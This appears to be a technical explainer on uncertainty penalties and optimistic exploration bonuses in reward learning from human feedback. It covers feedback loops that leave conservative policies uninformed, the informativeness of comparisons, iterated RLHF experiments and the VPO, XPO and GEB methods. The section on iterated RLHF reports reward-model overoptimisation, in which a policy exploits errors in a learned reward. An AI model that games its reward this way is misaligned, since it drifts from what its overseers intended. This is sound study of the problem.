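When the number of rounds isn't fixed in advance, the learner can use a failure probability of δ₀/t² in round t. The sum of 1/t² over all rounds is π²/6, so the total chance of failure is at most about 1.64δ₀, however long the learner runs.

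This widens the intervals only modestly, because their width grows with the square root of log(K/δ). With three options and δ = 1/T², going from 100 to 10,000 rounds makes the intervals 38% wider for the same number of labels. UCB1 uses a similar schedule, since its bonus √(2 log n/n(i)) corresponds to δ = 1/n⁴ after n choices. Under optimism, this slow growth also helps, because it raises the bonus of a neglected option until the learner tries it again.

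RLHF usually has only a few labelling rounds. Splitting a 5% chance of failure evenly across five rounds raises k for a single answer from 1.64 to 2.33, but barely changes α in the 100-feature example.

### The Bayesian objection

Petrik and colleagues argue that making bounds hold, the purpose k has served so far, is often the wrong aim. They start from a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over the possible rewards given the data, and ask which choice is best under different objectives.

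Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean minimises average regret. The best option's average reward doesn't depend on the choice, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average reward. Setting k above zero therefore can't improve the result and may make it worse.

If the aim is to maximize the reward that the policy will reach with 95% probability, the lower confidence bound is the right quantity to maximize. For a choice of a single option under a normal posterior, the right multiplier on the standard deviation is 1.64, however many options there are. The posterior already takes the data into account, so picking the option with the highest bound doesn't make that bound less reliable. The proofs use larger multipliers because they treat the true rewards as fixed and require the bounds to hold whatever those rewards are.

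Petrik and colleagues mainly pursue a goal between these aims. They want to minimise the level that regret stays below with high probability, such as 90%. Maximising a lower confidence bound can do badly by this measure because it favours options with little uncertainty, which have little chance of turning out to be the best.

Suppose one option is known to be worth 0, and nine others have independent normal posteriors with a mean of 1.64 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer who sets k just above 1.64 picks the known option, while a greedy developer picks one of the other nine.

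| Choice | Average reward | Average regret | Regret stays below this with 90% probability | Chance of a reward below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known option | 0 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 0% |
| One of the nine | 1.64 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5% |

The penalty removes a 5% chance of a negative reward but lowers average reward by 1.64. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad negative rewards are.

In simulations with up to 100 options, Petrik and colleagues compared the greedy choice with a lower-bound rule whose multiplier is √(5d log(1/δ)), which is 24 for 50 features and δ = 0.1. The greedy choice had much lower regret, and the lower-bound rule did not beat it with any smaller multiplier they tried. Their own method did even better by choosing at random among several options, which hedges against any one of them being bad.

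These simulations assume that the posterior is right. The learner knew the distribution the rewards came from, so its estimates for options without labels were right on average. A reward model's estimates for unfamiliar answers have no such guarantee. If most of these answers are bad, a good posterior would give them low means, and the greedy choice would avoid them without a penalty. When the posterior doesn't reflect this, a positive k partly makes up for the error.

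*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) tests a Bayesian alternative to penalties. In its simplest example, one option gives a reward half the time and the other never appears in the data. With a large penalty, the agent always picks the familiar option. Without a penalty, the agent trains on an ensemble of possible rewards and learns to try the unfamiliar option briefly, then keep whichever is better. It loses a little reward when the unfamiliar option is worse and gains a lot when it is better.

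Their full algorithm matched leading conservative methods across 33 datasets and beat the best previous results on seven. It did best on low-quality data, where good behaviour is likely to be missing, and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage. But it can correct a bad guess only because it observes rewards while acting, and it still uses uncertainty to determine when to stop relying on simulated experience.

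### Matching k to the cost of mistakes

The right k depends on how much harm an overestimate does compared with an underestimate. According to *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025), acting on a calibrated model should give higher average utility than planning for the worst outcome in a prediction set, but it will probably lead to more critical mistakes.

Suppose the developer has to replace an uncertain reward with a single estimate, and each point of overestimation is c times as bad as a point of underestimation. The best estimate is then the value with a 1/(1 + c) chance that the true reward is below it. For a normal distribution, this estimate is k standard deviations below the mean, where k = 0 when c = 1, k = 0.84 when c = 4, k = 1.64 when c = 19 and k = 2.33 when c = 99. The calculation treats each estimate separately, so it is only a starting point for a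 policy that searches through many answers.

Future labels change c because they soon correct overestimates but don't correct underestimates of behaviour that the policy avoids. If underestimates become the more harmful mistake, c falls below 1 and k becomes negative, which turns the penalty into an optimistic bonus. For example, k is −0.84 when c = 1/4.

A developer should therefore raise k when mistakes are serious and no labels will follow, and lower it when mistakes are minor and later labels can correct them. For a brain stimulator that will run without further scores, the developer should set k to 2 or more and check that the spread is not too small. For a robot that might drop a few plates while the expert is still scoring, k can be zero or below.

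## How conservative policies gather uninformative labels over repeated rounds

When a developer collects labels in several rounds, the penalty kσ affects which answers get labeled as well as how the policy behaves. Each round's labels cover the answers that the current policy gives, and a pessimistic policy gives few answers whose rewards are uncertain. The reward predictor can therefore remain uncertain about those answers, and the penalty can continue to discourage them.

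### The feedback loop

The loop has five steps:

1. The predictor has few labels on some kind of answer, so its spread σ is wide.
2. The penalty lowers the answer's score by kσ.
3. Training makes the answer rare.
4. The next labelling round contains few examples of it, or none.
5. The developer refits the predictor, the spread is still wide, and the penalty stays.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows how strong the third step is. If the developer subtracts an uncertainty penalty kσ from the predicted reward μ in the KL-regularised objective, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref · exp((μ − kσ)/β). Suppose a policy would give some answer 10% of the time without the penalty. If β = 0.1 and kσ is 0.5 for this answer and 0 for the others, its odds fall by a factor of e⁵, about 150, and its share falls to 0.07%. In a round of 1,000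 comparisons, which contains 2,000 answers, the developer would expect to see this answer about 1.5 times instead of 200.

Within a single round, this is what the developer wants. The difficulty arises when the same policy also supplies the next round's labels.

Labels can become misleading even if the policy still produces an answer occasionally. People avoid what went badly the first time, so an unfairly bad impression lasts longer than an unfairly good one. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the effect occurs even when people only sample an option less after a bad start, rather than avoiding it completely. Suppose a robot's stacking method succeeds half the time. If the first attempt succeeds, the robot makes nine more, and if it fails, the robot makes one more. The observed success rate averages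 0.55 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The two cases are equally likely, so the estimate averages 0.40, below the true rate of 0.50. Pessimism adds to this bias because fewer labels also mean a wider spread in the reward estimates, which a pessimistic policy penalizes.

### The three-option example over many rounds

In the three-option example, method A had 400 labels with a mean of 0.60, B had 25 with a mean of 0.66, and C had 16 with a mean of 0.62. Suppose the true values are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.80, so C is by far the best. The pessimistic robot starts with A, as before, and the expert scores every new attempt. In the table, we assume that A's average stays at 0.60.

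| New attempts | Lower bound of A | Lower bound of B | Lower bound of C | Total reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.535 | 0.399 | 0.294 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.565 | 0.399 | 0.294 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 0.587 | 0.399 | 0.294 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.596 | 0.399 | 0.294 | 20,000 |

The robot loses 0.20 per attempt forever, because labels on A never change C's lower bound. If the developer raises the confidence level over time so that the bounds hold in every round, the intervals for B and C widen and their lower bounds fall further. Sentenac and colleagues prevent this fall by keeping the highest lower bound computed so far for each option, but this keeps C's lower bound at 0.294 without raising it.

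C's early scores were unlucky, but bad luck isn't the main cause. If C had averaged exactly 0.80 over its 16 attempts, its lower bound would have been 0.474, still below A's 0.535. If each attempt either passes or fails and the figures for A and B stay the same, C needs at least 14 successes out of 16 to overtake A, which happens about 35% of the time. A greedy robot would choose C after 11 or more successes, which happens about 92% of the time.

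Pessimism can also fail when every option starts with the same number of labels. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, model customers who each read all earlier reviews, choose one of two products and leave a review. Each product starts with N reviews. If all the customers are pessimistic, the better product may never sell again, and the probability of this is at least of order 1/√N when the products are close in quality and N is large enough for the intervals to be fairly narrow. The proof combines two events:

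1. The better product's first N reviews average less than some value q.
2. The worse product's average stays above q however many reviews it collects.

The worse product always has at least as many reviews as the better one, so its penalty is never larger and its lower bound stays higher. The same limit on the failure probability holds for greedy customers, and it doesn't depend on the degree of pessimism. So when products start with equal data, pessimism has no proven disadvantage against greedy choice here. Its particular weakness is with options like C that start with few labels.

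### Ways to break the lock

The simplest remedy is random choice. If the robot picks a method at random in 5% of its attempts, C receives a label about once in 60 attempts. About 53 new labels averaging 0.80 would raise C's lower bound above 0.60, a level that A's lower bound can't exceed for long. Collecting these labels takes about 3,200 attempts, over which the robot earns about 630 fewer points than if it always used C. After that, the random choices lose less than 0.01 points per attempt.

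Banihashem and colleagues prove that a small fraction of optimistic customers is enough to protect the rest from most of the loss, because everyone can read the optimists' reviews.

Getting episodes from an outside source is faster. If a human operator demonstrated method C 53 times and the expert scored the recordings, the robot could switch to it immediately. For a language model, the equivalent is to label answers that people or a different model wrote.

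Labels on A can also reduce the uncertainty about C if the predictor uses features that the two methods share. In a linear predictor with feature vectors of length 1, unlimited labels on A shrink the spread of an unlabelled C to √(1 − c²) of its original size, where c is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The spread falls to 44% when c = 0.9, but only to 87% when c = 0.5. The remaining uncertainty comes from what is distinctive about C, so more labels on A cannot reduce it.

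Varied situations can have a similar effect. Banihashem and colleagues cite proofs that greedy choice works well when rewards are linear and situations are diverse, since different situations call for different choices and shared features let results from one situation inform predictions in others. These assumptions are strong, but language models receive a wide variety of prompts. A style of answer that the policy avoids on one prompt may appear on another and get labeled there. This won't help if the penalty falls on the style itself, because the policy will then avoid it on every prompt.

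### What makes a comparison informative

Even the labels that a conservative policy does collect may do little to improve the predictor. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) measures the value of a comparison by its Fisher information, which determines how precisely the predictor's weights can be estimated from the data. Suppose the reward is linear, θ·φ, where θ is the vector of weights and φ is the vector of an answer's features. Let d be the first answer's features minus the second's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first answer wins with probability p = sigmoid(θ·d). Let h be 1 if the first answer wins and 0 otherwise.

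1. The log-likelihood of the result is h log p + (1 − h) log(1 − p).
2. Its derivative with respect to θ is (h − p)d.
3. The average of this derivative times its own transpose is p(1 − p)ddᵀ, because h has variance p(1 − p).

The information from a dataset is the sum of these matrices, and with many labels the covariance of the estimated weights is approximately the inverse of that sum. The matrix ddᵀ contains information only about the direction in which the two answers differ. A thousand comparisons between a long and a short answer that are otherwise alike can give a precise estimate of how much people value length, but no information about tone.

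The next table covers the simplest case, a single feature with a true weight of 1, so the difference in the feature equals the difference in reward. The last column gives the number of comparisons needed to estimate the weight with a standard error of 0.1.

| Difference d | Winning probability p | Information p(1 − p)d² | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.002 | 40,100 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.059 | 1,700 |
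| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 510 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.420 | 240 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.283 | 350 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.021 | 4,700 |

Comparing two near-identical answers provides almost no information because people have little basis for preferring one. Comparing answers of very unequal quality also provides little, because the outcome is predictable. Shen and colleagues liken this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's skill.

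The most informative pairs differ a lot in their features but little in their total reward. Suppose two features both have a weight of 1, and one answer has two more units of the first feature while the other has two more of the second. The answers are equally good, so p is 0.5, and the information about either weight, with the other known, is 0.25 · 2² = 1. This is more than twice the highest value in the table.

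Comparisons that already provide little information provide even less when judges are inattentive. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models low attention as a factor that shrinks the effect of the reward difference on people's choices. Halving this factor cuts the maximum information per label to a quarter.

### Narrow policies and weak opponents

A pessimistic policy tends to produce both kinds of poor comparison. Suppose a language model can give three kinds of answer to a prompt, and a labelling round collects 1,000 pairs of answers. If the policy uses the three kinds equally often, about 333 pairs contain two answers of the same kind, and about 222 compare the first kind with the third. If the penalty has raised the first kind to 98% of answers and left the others at 1% each, about 960 pairs contain two answers of the same kind, and only about 20 compare the first with the third.

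In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. Two of its sixteen answers, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", mean the same thing, so asking a person to choose between them would waste a label. A person's choice between two other answers, "positive" and "Neutral.", would show which reading is right.

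Developers sometimes add contrast by taking the second answer from the reference policy. *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why this stops working as the policy improves. If the current answer is worth 5 points more than the reference answer, it wins 99.3% of the time. An answer worth 6 points more than the reference wins 99.8% of the time. Telling these rates apart at two standard errors takes about 2,000 comparisons for each answer, while comparing the two good answers directly takes about 15. The paper's method therefore periodically replaces the policy that supplies the second answer with a more recent one.

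Comparing answers to different prompts can also produce larger differences. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that, under its assumptions about how scores vary, such pairs differ more in reward on average than pairs for the same prompt. Shen and colleagues found that including them made labelling significantly more efficient. As the table shows, larger differences help only up to a point, but the differences between a very uniform policy's answers are well below that point.

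### Four rounds with a gold reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured what happens when developers repeat the whole cycle. Their policy had 410 million parameters and most of their reward models had 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human judges. Each of the four rounds had the same steps:

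1. The latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model labelled each pair.
3. The researchers trained a new reward model, always from the same starting checkpoint.
4. They trained a policy on it with 6,000 steps of PPO and a very small KL coefficient of 0.0001.

Nearly every variant was run with eight random seeds. Most had no penalty for uncertainty, so their results show what happens when a policy explores passively, through the randomness of its own answers.

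Overoptimisation became less severe with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances regardless of how the researchers combined the comparisons. Predicted and gold scores also moved closer together. But the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

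Keeping comparisons from earlier rounds helped most. Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds led to higher gold scores than those trained on the latest comparisons alone, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round the full dataset was four times as large, so much of this gain may come from quantity. With the total size held constant, reward models trained on a sample from all rounds did only slightly better than those trained on the latest comparisons, which is weak evidence that varied sources of answers help in themselves.

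The most robust choice was to restart the policy from the original supervised model in each round. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to falling entropy, which means that the policy's answers had become less varied. Starting partway between the old starting point and the latest policy led to steady improvement, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

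The continued policy's failure is consistent with the argument about narrow policies, since its labels came from answers with little variety. But the policy's low entropy could also explain the failure more directly. A policy with low entropy rarely tries anything new during PPO, so it might have failed even with a perfect reward model.

Wolf and colleagues also describe how repeated rounds could end at a performatively stable reward model. A reward model is performatively stable if the developer can train a policy on it, label that policy's answers, refit the reward model and get the same one back. The policy then has no errors left to exploit on the answers it gives. Repeated rounds are guaranteed to converge to such a model only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in behaviour, which PPO doesn't ensure. A stable reward model can also still be wrong about answers that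 the policy never gives. The robot that always uses A ends up at a stable point, with an accurate estimate of A and no reason to try C.

### Labels from fixed, current and varied policies

Asghari and colleagues compared four sources of labels for a language model with 9 billion parameters. A much larger reward model, trained on human feedback, simulated people's choices.

- **Fixed:** the initial policy wrote all the answers.
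- **Periodic:** the researchers retrained the policy after every 25,600 choices and used the new one.
- **Current:** they updated the policy after every 64 choices.
- **Varied:** they updated it in the same way, but labelled the pair of answers whose outcome was most uncertain.

The fixed policy's labels were the least useful. The varied method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the fixed policy's result with 200,000. The two methods with frequent updates also used a modified training rule that prevents a collapse in performance, which accounts for some of this gain. The projected 1,000-fold gain with a million choices is extrapolated from fitted curves.

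None of the four methods penalised uncertain rewards, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about pessimism. A policy trained with a heavy penalty may change little between rounds, and its labels would then resemble those from the fixed policy.

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) varies the weight on a bonus for novel answers over three rounds. With a small weight, the policy still collected some novel answers in each round, but its lack of exploration limited its final performance. The best mix of labels may also change during training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) divides training into an early stage that favours diverse answers and a later one that favours high-quality answers, and proposes a test for when to switch.

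### Direct tests of pessimistic collection

The most direct evidence comes from simulated robots that learn from true rewards. In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) studied two leading algorithms. Each trains two networks to estimate an action's long-term value and uses the lower estimate. The lower of two estimates equals their mean minus one standard deviation, so these algorithms are pessimistic with k = 1.

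Both algorithms also collect their own data. As the policy moves towards the actions with the highest lower bound, it tries a narrower range of actions. If the bound is highest there because of an error, the policy needs to try actions further away to discover this, but it has almost stopped trying them. Ciosek and colleagues call this pessimistic underexploration and report evidence of it in a simulated four-legged robot. The usual remedy, a reward for randomness, keeps the range from collapsing completely but doesn't direct the policy towards the actions that would correct the error.

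*Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar problem in agents that train on a fixed dataset and then keep learning by acting. A pessimistic algorithm can explore too conservatively and learn slowly, while an optimistic one can make poor use of the old data and suddenly perform worse.

There is much less evidence from RLHF. Coste and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues both tested uncertainty penalties, but they trained their reward models once, before optimising the policy. Xu and colleagues also limit their pessimistic reward model to a fixed dataset, and note that collecting preferences online would let a developer cover high-quality policies at a higher cost.

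One of Wolf and colleagues' variants comes closest to a direct test. It scored each answer by the lowest score from the reward models of all rounds so far. If the models' scores were independent and normal, the implied k would rise from 0 in the first round to about 1.0 in the fourth. This rule didn't match training one model on all the comparisons when the reward models had 70 million parameters, but it came close by the fourth round when they had 160 million.

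This result gives no sign that pessimism stopped the policy from improving, but four rounds may be too few to show a lock, and the experiment didn't measure which better answers the policy missed. Also, if the first round's model underrates an answer, the rule's minimum stays low in every later round, even when new labels show that the answer is good. Refitting an ordinary ensemble to all the labels would correct the estimate.

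### Errors that conservative collection repairs

Despite the feedback loop, a pessimistic policy can still correct the errors that do the most immediate harm. If every member of an ensemble overrates the same answer, the penalty doesn't offset the error, but the policy then gives that answer often and collects many labels on it.

Suppose five reward models all give an answer a score of 2.0 when its true value is 0.2. They correctly score a typical reference answer at 0.6. The models therefore predict that people will prefer the overrated answer 80% of the time, but people prefer it 40% of the time. A hundred comparisons between the two answers are enough to reveal the error.

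However, if the policy gives the overrated answer every time and the developer draws both members of each pair from it, the labels can't show that the answer is worse than the alternatives. The developer can avoid this by pairing some of the policy's answers with the reference policy's. These pairs are informative while the current policy's advantage is small or in doubt. Keeping the comparisons from earlier rounds also preserves some contrast between answers, which may be part of why carrying over all the data worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

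Errors with a wide spread are different, because the policy avoids those answers and so they get no labels. If the predictor overrates such an answer, avoiding it does no harm, but the error remains and can cause harm if the developer later lowers k. If the answer is better than anything the policy currently gives, the policy keeps missing it, as the robot misses C. Repeated rounds can therefore make a pessimistic policy steadily more reliable but still leave it well short of the best available behaviour.

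## Optimistic exploration bonuses in learning from human feedback

An optimistic bonus raises the reward of uncertain behaviour, so the policy tries answers that a pessimistic policy would avoid. ExPLORe adds such bonuses to old recordings, but an agent that learns from human feedback can also apply them to its own new behaviour. In robotics, researchers have computed the bonus from disagreement within an ensemble. For language models, several recent methods build optimism into how they fit the reward, without estimating uncertainty.

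### Ensemble disagreement as a bonus

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called RUNE. It trains three reward networks on the same comparisons from different random starting weights, and the agent then maximises

μ + k_t · σ, with k_t = k₀(1 − ρ)^t.

Here t counts training steps and ρ is the decay rate. With k₀ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.0001, the weight halves about every 6,900 steps. The networks' outputs lie between −1 and 1, so the bonus never exceeds about 0.05. The bonus is much smaller than a confidence bound would require, and it mainly affects choices between behaviours with similar predicted rewards.

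Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. A program with access to the true reward acted as the teacher and compared short clips of behaviour. The table shows mean success rates and standard deviations over five runs.

| Task | Comparisons | Without bonus | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweeping | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |
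| Unlocking a door | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Closing a door | 500 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Closing a window | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.51 ± 0.27 |

RUNE never did worse than the same algorithm without the bonus, but the evidence for each task is weak. Four successful runs and one failure give a success rate of exactly 0.80 ± 0.40, so some of RUNE's gains may come from a single run. Bonuses for visiting unfamiliar situations also sped up learning, but less than RUNE did. On the door-opening task, RUNE's reward predictor ended up closer to the true reward.

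*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles et al., 2025) used the same idea to teach a small drone to fly vertical loops. Its method, REC, adds |X| to the predicted mean, where X is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average bonus is about 0.8σ, a much larger multiple than RUNE's. With 1,000 simulated comparisons, REC reached 88.4% of the score the drone achieved when trained directly on a hand-written reward formula, compared with 55.2% for a standard preference-based method. REC also changes the training loss and periodically resets ensemble members, so the bonus doesn't explain the whole gain.

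They then replaced the simulated comparisons with 1,000 from a person, and the resulting policy flew the loops on a real drone. That person had designed the hand-written formula, but their choices matched it on only 60.7% of the pairs.

### Optimism in the fitting of the reward

A trustworthy spread is hard to obtain for a large language model. The alternative is to look for a reward function that fits the comparisons well and would also allow a policy to earn a lot. Let L(r) be the usual loss on the comparisons, summed over the dataset, and let J\*(r) be the highest value of the KL-regularised objective that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. An optimistic fit minimises

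L(r) − α · J\*(r),

where α is the weight on optimism. If the comparisons determine an answer's reward precisely, raising it makes L much worse. If they say little about it, raising it costs almost nothing.

A simple case shows the connection with confidence bounds. Suppose people score each option separately, the errors are normal and there is no KL penalty. The loss for giving an option the reward r is (r − μ)²/(2σ²). Minimising this loss minus αr gives r = μ + ασ², and the minimum value is −α(μ + ασ²/2). The optimistic fit therefore favours the option with the highest μ + (α/2)σ². The term (α/2)σ² is the variance penalty from the earlier ensemble methods with its sign reversed.

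Three papers from May 2024 turned this idea into practical training losses. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPO, *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) introduced XPO, and *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) introduced SELM. All three methods build on DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons.

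The derivation for VPO has five steps:

1. The closed form of the KL-regularised policy gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x), where c(x) = β log Z(x).
2. Substituting this into the KL-regularised objective leaves only c(x), so J\*(r) is the average of c(x) over prompts.
3. Comparisons do not determine c(x). VPO therefore fixes the level of reward by requiring that it average zero over the answers of a chosen calibration policy, π_cal.
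4. Averaging the equation in step 1 over those answers gives J\*(r) = −β · average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) under π_cal.
5. The optimistic objective becomes the DPO loss plus αβ · average of log π(y|x) under π_cal, apart from a constant.

Minimising the added term makes the calibration policy's answers less likely. Other answers become more likely because probabilities must add up to one. The DPO loss counteracts this shift wherever it conflicts with people's comparisons.

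XPO uses almost the same loss. Each labelled pair has one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy. The added term is the log-probability of the reference policy's answers. SELM subtracts the reward of a reference answer inside J\*, which cancels c(x) and gives the same kind of term.

Xie and colleagues show that without deliberate exploration, learning can be slow even in a problem with just two answers. With β = 0.01, greedy sampling can miss the better answer for about 134,000 rounds because the reference policy almost never gives it.

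### A numerical example and the pessimistic version

Suppose that the reference policy gives a common answer 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time, and that the rare answer wins 70% of n comparisons between them. Let β = 0.5 and α = 2, and use the reference policy for calibration. Setting the derivative of VPO's loss to zero gives

fitted win rate − observed win rate = (α/n) · (π(rare) − π_ref(rare)).

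The table shows how often the resulting policy gives the rare answer. The last column comes from reversing the sign of the bonus.

| Comparisons | No bonus | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The bonus has a large effect when labels are few and almost none when they are plentiful, as an uncertainty bonus should. It raises the reward of any answer the policy already gives more often than the reference policy does, whether or not that answer is rare. If the rare answer had lost 7 of the 10 comparisons, its share without a bonus would be 2.0%, and the optimistic bonus would lower it to 1.7%.

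An answer with an unlucky start may therefore need a larger α, which can give the loss two separate minima, one for each answer. Training that starts near the reference policy may settle in the wrong one. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is non-convex and expect it to become harder to optimise as β shrinks.

With a fixed dataset, Mei and colleagues reverse the sign and minimise L(r) + α · J\*(r). This training loss rewards the new policy for keeping the answers of the calibration policy, π_cal, likely. If π_cal is the reference policy, the added term is a KL penalty averaged over the reference policy's answers instead of the new policy's. If π_cal consists of the preferred answers in the dataset, the term resembles a known remedy for DPO's tendency to make even preferred answers less likely.

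Mei and colleagues prove that this method chooses the policy with the highest value of

minimum over r of [J(r, π) + L(r)/α],

where J(r, π) is the KL-regularised objective for policy π under reward r. An imagined adversary picks the least favourable rewards but pays for contradicting the comparisons. In the simple case with separately scored options, this amounts to subtracting α/2 times the variance of the policy's average reward. The penalty is then on the average, as in AdvPO.

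The bound on the loss shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, but it also depends on how well the data cover the learned policy. The guarantee for pessimistic maximum likelihood is stronger in this respect because it requires coverage only of the best policy.

Mei and colleagues tested optimistic and pessimistic VPO on small bandit problems, averaging results over 50 runs. With a suitable α, optimistic VPO had slightly higher regret than plain fitting during the first 100 rounds but lower regret in the long run. Pessimistic VPO consistently lost less than plain fitting on fixed datasets. Xie and colleagues report that, in a preliminary language-model test, XPO matched non-exploratory versions of DPO with significantly fewer comparisons.

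### The claim that the bonus does nothing

Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that the theory behind these bonuses fails. Their lemma states that fitting the reward with L(r) − α · J\*(r) and then training a KL-regularised policy on it gives the same policies as fitting with L(r) alone.

The proof follows from the first two steps of the derivation above:

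1. Any reward function can be written as β log(π/π_ref) + c(x), where π is the best policy for that reward.
2. Comparisons depend only on reward differences, so c(x) cancels and L depends only on π.
3. J\*(r) is the average of c(x), so it doesn't depend on π.
4. The objective therefore splits into a part that depends only on π, which is the ordinary DPO loss, and a part that depends only on c(x). The bonus has no influence on which π is best.

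Adding the same amount c(x) to the reward of every answer to a prompt x raises the bonus but changes neither the comparisons nor the policy. The combined objective therefore has no minimum, because c(x) can grow without limit. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by substituting β log(π/π_ref) for the reward, which sets c(x) to zero and makes the bonus exactly zero.

The lemma no longer holds once a baseline fixes the reward's overall level. VPO requires the average reward under π_cal to be zero, so c(x) must equal −β times the average of log(π/π_ref) under π_cal, at least on average over prompts. The third step then fails, because changing the policy changes J\*. In the two-answer example with 10 comparisons, the bonus with this constraint raises the rare answer's share from 0.38 to 0.69. The lemma still applies when a developer trains a separate reward model with the bonus without fixing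 its overall level.

Li and colleagues accept that the losses used in SELM, XPO and VPO work in practice, and attribute this to adaptations and approximations. They object that VPO's implementation replaces the calibration policy with rejected answers, whose rewards need not average zero. When comparisons leave the level of reward undetermined, any fixed set of answers can serve as the zero point, so a nonzero average matters less than it may seem. The greater problem is that rejected answers change during training, whereas Mei and colleagues' proof requires a fixed calibration policy.

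Li and colleagues also argue that the bonus pulls the policy towards the reference policy when another divergence replaces KL. With the Hellinger distance, for example, the bonus becomes proportional to the average of √(π/π_ref) over the reference policy's answers, an average that is highest when the two policies are equal.

This result also depends on the constant. Let u = π/π_ref, and let the regulariser be β times the average of f(u) under π_ref, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. The reward is then βf′(u) + c(x), and Li and colleagues' formula corresponds to c(x) = 0. Requiring the reward to average zero under the reference policy instead turns the bonus into

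β · average of [(u − 1)f′(u) − f(u)] under π_ref.

By convexity, the bracketed term is never negative, and it equals zero at u = 1. The pinned bonus is therefore lowest when the policy matches the reference, so it pushes the policy away from the reference.

### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li and colleagues propose a replacement, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), based on a condition for optimism. The bonus must push an answer's probability up more strongly, or down less strongly, the less often past policies gave that answer. Because the mixture of past policies is hard to calculate, they use the reference policy instead.

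Under KL regularisation, GEB is the average of a function u over the reference policy's answers. Here u now stands for any suitable function that falls as π(y|x) rises. Three versions set u to −π, 1/π and arctanh(1 − π), up to constants. Setting u to −log π gives the term in XPO and SELM, so GEB includes the earlier practical losses as special cases. In practice, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected answers, to avoid making preferred answers less likely.

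The condition does not depend on how many labels an answer has, so an answer that is rare under the reference policy counts as unexplored even if it is already well labelled. A KL penalty has the same limitation as a substitute for an uncertainty penalty.

Li and colleagues trained two language models for three rounds, with another reward model supplying the preferences. The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting model.

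| Method | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without a bonus | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

The older bonuses beat plain DPO in only three of six cases. GEB did better, but its gains were small compared with the standard deviation between repeated DPO runs, which was 1.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. When Li and colleagues ran each experiment five times, the gain from the −π version was statistically significant with Mistral but not with Llama.

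The benefit was larger on problems that the starting model seldom solved. Li and colleagues selected 12,000 mathematics problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. They measured the share of test problems that each trained model solved at least once in 16 attempts. On OlympiadBench, this share was 57.8% with DPO and 64.6–65.8% with GEB. On the 2025 AIME competition, it was 23.2% with DPO and 28.2–29.5% with GEB. A program checked the answers, so these gains don't depend on a reward model's scores.

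### Why large reward ranges are expensive

Exploration uses labels, and the guarantees for VPO and XPO weaken quickly as the range of rewards grows, because lopsided comparisons give little information about the size of a reward gap. If one answer is R points better than another and R is large, an error in the predicted win rate produces a reward error about e^R times as large. Estimating a reward gap with a standard error of 0.25 takes about 80 comparisons when the gap is 1, 2,400 when it is 5, and 350,000 when it is 10.

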